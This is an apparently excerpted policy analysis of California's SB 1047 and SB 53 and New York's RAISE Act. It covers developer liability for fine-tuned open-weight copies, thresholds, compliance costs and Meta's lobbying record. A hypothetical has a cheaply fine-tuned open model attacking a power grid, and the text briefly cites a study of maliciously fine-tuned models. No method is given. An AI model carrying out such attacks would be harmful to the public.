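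In the signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul also said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of what it knows. This concession is sensible because an open-weight developer may learn of an attack from the news and have no logs to consult.

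### A two-million-dollar fine-tune

Suppose a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $200 million, and posts the weights. A stranger spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy for hacking. Acting with no meaningful human oversight, the copy attacks a regional power grid and does $1.5 billion in property damage. At 2024 prices, the stranger's $2 million buys about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of the original training compute.

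| | SB 1047, June rewrite | SB 1047, final | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company, before release** | Reasonable assurance that neither the model nor derivatives pose an unreasonable risk; no release if they do | Reasonable care to the same end; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk assessments | Close to SB 53 |
| **Is the company answerable for the stranger's copy?** | Yes, if it broke a duty | Probably, if it broke a duty, but the wording leaves a gap | Only for its own framework, statements and reports | Close to SB 53 |
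| **Company, after the attack** | Arguably a report within 72 hours | Arguably a report within 72 hours | Probably a report within 15 days of discovery | Probably a report within 72 hours, stating what it doesn't know |
| **Top penalty for a first violation** | 10% of development cost, excluding labour; damages also available | $20 million; damages also available | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Stranger's duties under the text** | None | None | None | None |

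The gap in the final version of SB 1047 looks like a drafting mistake. Its definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out the stranger's $2 million copy. The drafters almost certainly meant to include it, and the unsigned summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version.

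Meta's lawyers would have been unwise to rely on this gap. The Attorney General could have argued that the original model, which was plainly covered, had materially enabled the attack. The bill also required Meta's testing to address the risks from later modification, however the modified model was classified. Meta would have had a weak case on either reading if it had never tried fine-tuning its model for hacking. A thorough attempt that found little danger, with the results recorded, would have given it a real defence even after a $1.5 billion loss.

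Under SB 53 the company could pay nothing, because the attack alone does not prove that the company broke the law's disclosure rules or its own framework. The company also may not have to report the incident, because the law requires reports of incidents involving the developer's own frontier models and doesn't specify whether a copy altered by a stranger still counts as one.

The stranger faces prosecution and lawsuits under ordinary law but has no duties under any of the four texts. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 1047, the stranger spent too little to count as a developer, or even to require the company renting out the computers to check their identity.

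The victims could still sue the original developer under existing negligence law, and SB 53 doesn't affect such claims. How a court would apply that law to freely released weights is uncertain. Newsom's veto spared Meta public enforcement and pre-release duties, but it didn't free the company from all responsibility for what people do with Llama.

### Whether withholding weights costs more than it gains

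Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all have a direct interest in open models, wrote to Wiener that these models lower the cost of entry for small businesses, universities and researchers, and let outsiders test a model's abilities and risks. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. The three organisations wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and users according to what each could technically do. They praised CalCompute, but singled out the tests for derivatives as a burden that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to meet.

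They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is persuasive against requiring developers to certify what users will do, but less persuasive about danger, because a kidnapper can write the note by hand. The final bill excluded harms to which the model made no material difference, so it would not have covered a case like the ransom note.

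The letter is dated 8 August, when the bill still included the "reasonable assurance" standard and the Frontier Model Division. After the amendments, Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but still opposed the bill. It now objected, for example, that the new board would have power over compute thresholds but no legal requirement to update them as AI proved safe. That was not quite fair to the final text, which required yearly updates so that the law covered models posing a significant risk. Mozilla didn't mention derivatives this time, which may mean the amendments had eased that concern.

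The International Center for Law & Economics and its allies went further in a coalition letter against an earlier version of the bill, calling it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They also argued that researchers need open models to study how AI works internally and how to make it safe. The second point is a serious one because some of that research requires access to the weights, as does the work on removing and strengthening safeguards.

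Like Meta, Lofgren thought that liability for downstream misuse would discourage open releases, and she pointed out that Meta had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules. She accepted that the risks of open release might justify discouraging it, but said that current evidence, including federal evidence, suggested otherwise. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks.

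She also cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, whose *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues for measuring marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They list six things a study should establish: the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the marginal risk, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They applied this framework to published research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was insufficient to show how large the marginal risk was.

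Lofgren's conclusion went further than this evidence supports. The lack of proper measurements is a reason for better studies, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The NTIA's advice covered the open models available in mid-2024, all of which were below SB 1047's threshold. It was good evidence against restricting Llama 3.1, which the bill did not restrict, but it provided little evidence about a model several times larger.

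Wiener's reply also had gaps. He did not answer Lofgren's argument about liability for downstream misuse, which was central to the open-source case, and he did not mention the NTIA report. He did correct her on the kill switch, cite security experts who thought that AI models were fast approaching dangerous abilities in biology, and point to new draft federal guidance on testing. He also said that insisting on complete standards first would mean never legislating. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

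The OpenAI experiment provides some of the missing measurement. Wallace and colleagues found that their maliciously trained model might add slightly to the biological abilities already available from other open models, but did not substantially advance them. The marginal risk of releasing that model was low, so withholding it would have had little benefit. The result also shows a limit on what any one state can achieve. Once another developer has released weights of similar ability, Meta protects hardly anyone by keeping its own private, and Llama's users still lose access to the model.

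That reasoning works much less well for the first model to reach a dangerous level, because no comparable weights are available yet. If a company wrongly keeps such a model private, it can release it six months later, having delayed other people's research and products by that long, but it can't take back a model it wrongly released. For models near or below the 2024 frontier, the evidence favours Meta's view that withholding does more harm than good. Meta's opponents had the stronger argument for caution about the more powerful models SB 1047 was written to cover, but neither side had measurements to show where the danger began.

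## The startup objection tested against thresholds and compliance costs

Opponents of SB 1047 made two claims about startups, often without distinguishing them. One was that startups would have to comply with the bill themselves. The other was that startups build on open models and would suffer if large developers stopped releasing them. Either claim could be true without the other, and the bill's thresholds address only the first.

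### Who made which claim

Meta's claim about startups was indirect. Rob Sherman's letter, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called open models a "key avenue" for startups. In the passages quoted in the press, Sherman does not warn that startups would have to write safety protocols or hire auditors.

The direct claim came mostly from investors and founders. In June 2024, Y Combinator published an open letter signed by over 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener quoted it at length in his reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). The letter said that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse and that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software". It also made a version of the indirect claim, warning that the bill could hamper open-source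 AI and competition, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024).

Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case for the startup objection. In June, its partner Anjney Midha described the bill as "designed to apply to models trained above certain compute and cost thresholds" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). By 2 August, the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, had written to Wiener that it "applies to startups because of its arbitrary and shifting threshold" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). In the same letter, the firm said it had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, which gave it both a financial stake and knowledge of the business. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen also sat on Meta's board, but the firm and Meta made different arguments.

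### The direct claim in 2024

Andreessen Horowitz argued that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" SB 1047's $100 million threshold, citing the many startups that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Money raised is a poor measure because it also pays for salaries, failed experiments and several models, while the bill counted the compute used to train one model.

Some startups could still have met the thresholds, because neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act had a revenue test. A two-year-old lab with no customers and a billion dollars from investors would have had the same duties as Google. Wiener wrote that his bill applied to "only large labs, not startups", but a venture capitalist would call that lab a startup. Much of their disagreement is over which companies count as startups.

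The firm also argued, wrongly, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The original developer kept the duties for a lightly modified copy, which is what Meta complained about.

The bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The letter used it to count three existing models that were trained from scratch: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. It predicted that the number of models under the law would at least triple within a year. The bill covered none of the three, so the starting count should have been zero.

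Andreessen Horowitz had a better point about the fine-tuning rule. The draft it was reading did not yet include the rule's $10 million minimum, so Wiener's repeated claim that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million was not quite accurate. His letter says once that a model could also be covered through fine-tuning, but leaves this out in several other places.

The objection about jail concerned the draft's requirement that developers certify certain facts about risk under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake doesn't qualify. Andreessen Horowitz granted that he was generally correct, but said officers would be swearing to judgments about risk that nobody could make precisely. That is a fair complaint about the certificate, but it doesn't support the claim that the bill directly threatened startups, since only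 developers above the thresholds had to sign one.

### A startup that spends $20 million on fine-tuning

A hypothetical startup with $50 million in yearly revenue spends $20 million on computing to fine-tune someone else's open model. In this example, the open model itself took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. No open model was that large in 2024, so this is the case most favourable to the direct claim. At the 2024 price of about a dollar per 10^18 operations, $20 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 operations.

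| | Test the startup would have to meet | Does it have duties at 2024 prices? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, final** | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No | Compute a third cheaper |
| **SB 53** | Using more than 10^26 operations itself | No | Compute at less than a fifth of the price, and then only the lighter duties |
| **RAISE Act, June 2025** | Over $100 million of total spending on training frontier models | No | Several more projects of this size, if the resulting models count as frontier models |
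| **RAISE Act, as enacted** | Same as SB 53 | No | Same as SB 53 |

The startup escapes all four, but only narrowly under SB 1047. If the price of computing halved every two years, $20 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations after about 14 months. The startup would then become the developer of a new covered model and need its own safety protocol, shutdown capability and yearly outside audit. That would be a real burden on a company with $50 million in revenue. The state could have raised the threshold from 2027, but there was no guarantee that it would.

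SB 53 avoids this problem. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the original training run counts in deciding whether the model is a frontier model, but not whether the startup is a frontier developer. The startup can therefore own a modified frontier model without taking on a frontier developer's duties.

The revenue test counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. If Meta bought a small laboratory that trained frontier models, the laboratory would immediately become a large developer. A minority investment from a venture fund would not normally have that effect.

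### Whether cheaper compute brings in smaller firms

A fixed number of operations gets cheaper to perform every year, so companies with smaller budgets can reach it over time. Andreessen Horowitz compared SB 1047 to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. The comparison exaggerates how near the problem is. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that the firm's letter gives for an iPhone 14, a phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

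If the price of compute halved every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $50 million in 2026, $25 million in 2028 and $12.5 million in 2030. This would not have brought more firms training from scratch under SB 1047, because the bill also required the run to cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. As prices fell, the cost test would have excluded more models above the compute threshold.

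Other opponents made the opposite complaint to Andreessen Horowitz's. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute and signed by the International Center for Law & Economics, objected that a competitor could train a similar model six months later "and be subject to no regulation at all". The objection was correct for models trained from scratch. The worry about smaller firms is justified only for fine-tuning.

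The startup objection applies more naturally to SB 53, which has no minimum cost. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls this potential "scope creep". To address it, the statute requires the Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year, but Orrick warns that there is "no guarantee the thresholds will keep pace". The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

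A small firm that crossed SB 53's computing threshold would have only the lighter duties, which are much less than SB 1047 would have imposed. The heavier duties also depend on a revenue threshold, which cheaper computing would not lower. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A founder could reasonably read the second finding as a warning, though it creates no obligations.

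### Leading models below the line

So far the compute floor has missed some frontier models rather than caught startups. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

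SB 53's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anthropic's figure includes them too, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. On the plain wording of the law, then, most of the year's Claude models are probably not frontier models, and Anthropic could have released them without the report that SB 53 requires.

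This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. "Most" allows for larger models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that the company's strongest ones used more compute. But a rival that stayed below the threshold could sell models as capable as some of the best of 2026 and have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

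The disclosure badly weakens the direct claim that the law burdens startups today. If a leading laboratory can build much of its model range with fewer than 10^26 operations, few startups will need to exceed that threshold. But the disclosure also makes a future expansion of the law more likely. The Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 on how to make the definition fit models "at the frontier", and the obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold, which would bring in smaller developers along with the Anthropic models now left out.

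The alternatives all have drawbacks. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Developers can't apply a test of the finished model's abilities before training. Outsiders struggle to verify compute, at least without access to company records. Nesov, for example, had estimated that the initial training of one Claude generation took 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered the estimate after Kaplan's post. A lower compute threshold combined with a revenue or spending test would probably harm startups least, but it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

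### What compliance costs

There appears to be no solid published estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Opponents of SB 1047 didn't supply one for that bill either. Andreessen Horowitz said certification would "substantially increase the costs" of startups, and the R Street Institute letter called compliance "expensive and time consuming", but neither gave a figure. Supporters who said the large laboratories already did most of the work didn't estimate the cost of the rest.

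The duties themselves give a rough idea. A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish seven facts about each new frontier model:

- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

Developers commonly publish a description of a model, called a model card, when they release it. The card satisfies the law if it contains the required disclosures. Including them is probably a few days' work for a company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on training. Incident reporting costs little unless an incident occurs.

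A large developer has much more to do. Its framework must address ten topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework yearly, explain any material change within 30 days, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and send the state summaries of internal risks, by default every three months. New York also makes large developers share the cost of oversight. The cost of complying with SB 53 is hard to estimate because a company designs its own precautions and so partly determines how much it spends. A good estimate would also exclude testing the company would have done anyway, and the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

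Suppose, for illustration, that the work takes ten people at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. That would be 8 percent of revenue for the startup in the table, 0.8 percent for a company just over the $500 million line, and less than 0.004 percent for Meta, whose yearly revenue is well over $100 billion. The true cost could be several times higher or lower, but the ratios between the companies would stay the same. The duties may also grow. On 18 November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

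### Whether startups depend on open models

Meta's indirect claim depends on startups relying on open models, and many do. Understanding AI reported in 2024 that many startups used them because they couldn't afford to train their own, and The Markup reported that startups widely use open-source AI to hold down costs. Llama's 300 million downloads also suggest this, though that count may include students, banks and automated scripts that fetch the same file repeatedly. None of this evidence shows what share of startups would be in trouble without new open models, or how much it would cost them to switch.

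The bill would not have taken away the models startups already had. Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold, and copies on startups' own machines would have kept working. Andreessen Horowitz warned that businesses could "suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General had a model shut down, but that risk was greater for customers renting access to a closed model than for anyone with their own copy of the weights.

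Startups stood to lose future open models above the threshold, though few would have run such models on their own hardware. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors common at the time can hold. Most startups would rent access from a hosting company or choose a smaller model. Losing the large open models would still hurt them, because hosting companies compete on price to serve an open model, and developers use large models to help train small ones.

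Startups could also have turned to models from abroad. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six were already Chinese by a ranking method he helped devise. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, even though Newsom had vetoed the bill. We therefore can't infer much from Stoica's forecast about what SB 1047 would have done, but startups evidently had alternatives to American models, though some, such as those selling to government, might not have been able to use a Chinese one.

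Meta's claim was therefore partly right. Losing the largest American open models would have hurt startups to some degree, perhaps considerably for those building directly on them. But no one showed that this loss would threaten startups in general, and it depended on Meta's own decision about whether to keep releasing weights. The claim is much weaker against SB 53, which doesn't make the original developer answerable for derivatives.

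### Fixed costs and Meta's own position

Andreessen Horowitz argued that regulation helps "big tech" because big companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay outside counsel. This is standard economics, for the reason shown in the illustration above. But Meta, itself a big tech company, publicly fought SB 1047, when it would have had a commercial reason to keep quiet if the bill had mainly burdened its smaller competitors.

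The bill's thresholds exempted nearly all small companies, so it offered Meta little protection from smaller competitors. Its duties also weighed more on an open developer like Meta than on OpenAI or Google. Meta gains when startups build on Llama, because their work makes the model more useful and draws customers away from Meta's closed rivals. Meta's concern for startups therefore served its own interest, so its argument needs checking, but that interest alone is no reason to dismiss it.

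The fixed-cost argument is strongest for a new laboratory that has large investors but hardly any revenue and is training its first frontier model. SB 1047 would have given that laboratory the same duties as Meta. SB 53 exempts it from most of them until its revenue passes $500 million, which makes the later law clearly better for competition on this point.

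## Statements and lobbying records on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 left out nearly everything Meta had complained about in SB 1047, so opposition to the new bill would suggest that Meta objected to binding rules in general, not only to particular provisions. Press accounts differ on how Meta responded to SB 53.

In August 2025, *Meta to spend tens of millions on pro-AI super PAC* reported that Meta's lobbyists had "targeted" SB 53 earlier that year. Dataconomy, a technology news site, wrote that Meta's lobbying had "focused on" the bill, but the two passages are so similar that they are probably not independent evidence. After Newsom signed the bill, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited Politico's reporting that Meta had not publicly opposed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that a Meta spokesperson wrote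 that the company supported balanced AI regulation and that the law was "a positive step in that direction".

All of these accounts could be true, because a company can oppose a bill more or less openly. The most open way is a public letter or statement in its own name, like the one Rob Sherman sent in 2024. Less visibly, the company's own or hired lobbyists can press legislators in private. It can also leave the work to a trade group it belongs to, which lets it avoid taking a position itself. If a company stays silent, that is not evidence that it opposes the bill.

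### The legislature's records

In April 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded no timely opposition. Newsom's expert group published its report in June, and *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) recounted that Wiener's office then revised the bill to follow it more closely. The lobbying mentioned in the August reports therefore probably took place that summer, once the bill required companies to publish safety plans.

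Legislative staff list the organisations that have taken a position on a bill. The Senate's floor analysis, reproduced by GovBuddy, lists eight opponents of SB 53 as of 9 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated two days later, lists nine. Meta is not among the opponents or supporters in either analysis, while Anthropic registered its support with the Assembly committee. This is fairly good evidence that Meta sent no formal letter of opposition, but the lists would not show a private meeting between a lobbyist and a legislator.

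Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the tech industry. The text changed a great deal before the legislature passed it in September, and the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Wiener gave up independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covered, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models and would not have to publish them.

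Some of these changes mattered little to Meta, because its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, about 400 times the new revenue threshold, and a $10 million fine would barely have affected it. Removing the audits and the public disclosure about internal models probably mattered more. The staff did not record who had asked for which change.

The simplest explanation that fits the press reports is that Meta's lobbyists worked on the bill over the summer, perhaps to weaken it, and the company found the final version acceptable. Alternatively, Meta may have disliked the final bill and left the criticism to its trade groups. The spokesperson's statement does little to show which explanation is right, because Newsom had already signed the law. Criticism would have gained Meta nothing, while praise might have earned some goodwill from a governor who still had other tech bills to sign or veto.

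A friendly statement before the signing would be better evidence. AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* summarizes an interview that TechCrunch published six days before Newsom signed the bill, and it lists Meta and Anthropic among the bill's industry supporters. "Supporter" is probably too strong, since Lima-Strong, citing Politico, wrote that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill.

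Meta did not publicly fight SB 53, although it had more to lose from the bill than its rivals did. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that most frontier companies except Meta had already signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which requires safety frameworks and model cards. SB 53 contains similar duties. Meta's restraint is evidence against the idea that it publicly resists every binding rule, though it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists said in private.

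### Opposition through trade groups

The trade groups were much less restrained. The table lists the opponents named in the Assembly committee's analysis and shows which ones appear on Meta's published list of associations it worked with in 2025. Meta calls the list representative, so Meta may belong to groups that are not on it.

| Group | Position on SB 53, September 2025 | Named on Meta's list |
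|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose unless amended | Yes |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Oppose unless amended | Yes |
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Yes |
| Insights Association | Oppose unless amended | No |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Yes |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Yes |
| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | Yes |
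| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | No |
| Business Software Alliance | Oppose | No |

Six of the nine opponents were groups that Meta says it worked with. "Oppose unless amended" is milder than outright opposition, because the group offers to drop its opposition if it gets certain changes. The California Chamber and its allies took that position in July, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They kept it after the bill became weaker, although the staff warned in September that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

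The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet set out their objections in a joint letter, which the September analysis reproduces at length. They thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for more. They wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, mentioning open-source models in particular. This request was similar to Sherman's main complaint about SB 1047, and Meta had perhaps the most to gain from it of all the developers the law would cover. The signed law has no such exemption.

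Other parts of the letter were hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier position. The groups objected that the heavier duties applied only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. They argued that small developers could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's expert group had made the same point, which gave it some credibility, but changing the bill to address it would have put more duties on the startups that Meta had said it wanted to protect. The groups also criticized the whistleblower provisions at length, arguing that existing law was enough. Meta had said little about whistleblowers in 2024.

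The rest of the letter covered how the law would work in practice. The groups called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, since a company may not know all the facts by then. They also worried that hackers could steal the risk summaries held by the Office of Emergency Services. These are ordinary requests from companies that expect to be regulated, and several are reasonable. The objection to the fine was partly unnecessary, because the bill already tied penalties to the severity of the violation.

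CCIA and Chamber of Progress later urged Newsom to veto the bill, Lima-Strong reported. Chamber of Progress said the bill's "sweeping restrictions" would "chill" entrepreneurship in the state, according to IAPP. That description is odd because the law mostly requires large companies to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

Meta's trade groups opposed SB 53, but the record doesn't show that Meta directed them. Meta says that it does not always agree with its trade groups and that membership does not mean it endorses their policies. This has some merit. In the same session, Meta endorsed AB 1043, a California bill on age checks for apps, which TechNet initially opposed. A group with hundreds of members also can't take instructions from each of them. But Meta helped to fund organisations that fought SB 53, and it stood to benefit if they won. The arrangement suited Meta, whether or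 not Meta planned it, because the groups pressed for further cuts to the bill while the company avoided a second public quarrel with Wiener.

### The lobbying totals

Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began in 2010, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) put the total at nearly $5 million and reported a big jump in the second half of the year, when the legislature debated the stronger versions of SB 53.

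The filings don't show that this money was spent on a campaign against the bill. *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) explained that California requires companies to report their total lobbying spending each quarter, but not to break it down by bill. A company lists the bills it was active on, but need not state whether it wanted them to pass, fail or change. A company that spent a million dollars to kill a bill and one that made a single friendly phone call about it could both list it.

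Meta had many other interests in Sacramento, so SB 53 may account for a large share of its $4.6 million or almost none of it. Another bill it listed was AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight her. The Daily Journal found the figure hard to verify but thought her point had some merit. Ortiz and Johnson reported that four data center bills also died or were weakened that year after industry lobbying.

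Meta's lobbying spending in California does not track how openly it opposes frontier safety bills. It spent nearly $366,000 in the third quarter of 2024, LAist reported. In that quarter the legislature passed SB 1047, Meta publicly attacked it and Newsom vetoed it. Meta was also fighting proposals to make it pay for news. In 2025, when it did not publicly oppose SB 53, it spent an average of about $1.15 million a quarter, more than three times as much.

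Lobbying reports can also omit a company's campaign against a bill, as Google's conduct on another bill shows. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 and publicly stated a position on only one. It took no public position on AB 566, which required browsers to offer users a way to opt out of data sharing. Yet it emailed small business owners, under the name of a group it helps fund, asking them to sign a petition against the bill. Google reported no payments to that group for lobbying in California. This does not show that Meta did the same on SB 53.

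Google reported paying the California Chamber almost $100,000 for lobbying and TechNet $2,500. A figure of about $3.1 million for Meta's payments to the Chamber circulates online, but without a filing or period attached, so it needs checking against Meta's quarterly reports. If the figure is correct, covers 2025 and is included in Meta's record total of $4.6 million, about two-thirds of that total went to a single business group that lobbies on many subjects besides AI. That would strengthen the link between Meta and the Chamber's campaigns in general, but make the total even less useful as a measure of what Meta did about SB 53.

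The trade groups' spending is modest by comparison. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large tech companies, reported that TechNet and Chamber of Progress each spent about $200,000 on Sacramento lobbying in the first half of 2025, and that CCIA spent $60,000. Those sums cover every bill the groups worked on, and they predate the busiest weeks of the session.

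Meta also builds relationships with officials in ways that don't count as lobbying. CalMatters found that in 2025 Meta made 34 payments totaling $1,245,000 to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom and legislators of both parties. Newsom's spokesperson said such contributions do not influence the governor. The payments are legal and public, and nothing connects them to SB 53 in particular.

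When Meta announced its California super PAC in August, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Brian Rice, its vice president for public policy, warned that the way Sacramento regulates could "stifle innovation" and cause the state to lose its lead in technology, according to Dataconomy. Rice was criticizing the state's whole approach, not SB 53 specifically, but his comments suggest that Meta was not enthusiastic about the bill.

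### Meta's record in New York

Meta also lobbied on the RAISE Act. On 3 December 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Hochul's decision, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet had concentrated their New York spending on bills like this one. A companion article, *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), used state lobbying commission filings to show that a handful of big tech companies had raised their spending on AI policy since 2023.

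This is stronger evidence of direct lobbying than anything in the California record, because it ties Meta's spending to a small group of bills. It does not show what Meta wanted from Hochul's office that autumn, which could have been a veto or a narrower bill. Meta presumably preferred the final version to the one the legislature had passed, since Hochul's amendments brought the act close to SB 53, which Meta had called a positive step less than three months earlier. But Meta's lobbying may not have produced the change, because Hochul had her own reasons for following California and other companies were also lobbying her.

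The AI Alliance, which Meta helped found, campaigned against the RAISE Act, as it had against SB 1047. Meta names the Alliance among the groups it worked with in 2025, but the Alliance's campaign is no better evidence of Meta's position on the RAISE Act than its call for a veto was in California.

Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. The super PAC is separate from Meta's committees, though people sometimes connect Meta with the campaign against Bores. Its attacks are not evidence of what Meta thought of him or his bill.

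### The patchwork argument and federal preemption

Companies that accept some regulation of AI often argue that Congress should pass a single standard that displaces state laws, which is called preemption. A model released online reaches users in all fifty states at once, so its developer must obey every state's law. If those laws differ, the companies argue, the developer pays to meet several sets of definitions and deadlines, with little gain in safety. They also warn that the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country, although people elsewhere had no vote on it.

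The California Chamber of Commerce made this case well before SB 53. Its *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee* (2024) argued that AI safety was properly a federal matter. That August, its coalition letter, *Floor Alert* (2024), called for "a national approach" and warned that the rules were becoming fragmented. Lima-Strong reported that Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, responded to the signing of SB 53 by saying that the federal government should lead in governing a national market.

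*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta opposed state AI rules as a patchwork. On its own political engagement page, Meta also complains about a "patchwork of different laws" on teenagers' use of the internet and asks for legislation that would make app stores verify ages. The page links to lobbying reports from as late as the second quarter of 2026. Its paragraph on AI is vaguer, calling for "smart regulation" and "pro-innovation regulation" without mentioning preemption.

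The problem is worse for Meta than for a closed developer, which could in principle stop serving customers in a state whose law it found intolerable. Meta could hardly avoid any state's law without giving up open release.

Meta also spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company and nearly six times its California total. Its lobbying subjects in the last quarter of the year included AI regulation, children's online safety and chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent another $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Like the California totals, these figures don't show what Meta asked for, which could have been a national safety standard or simply an end to state laws.

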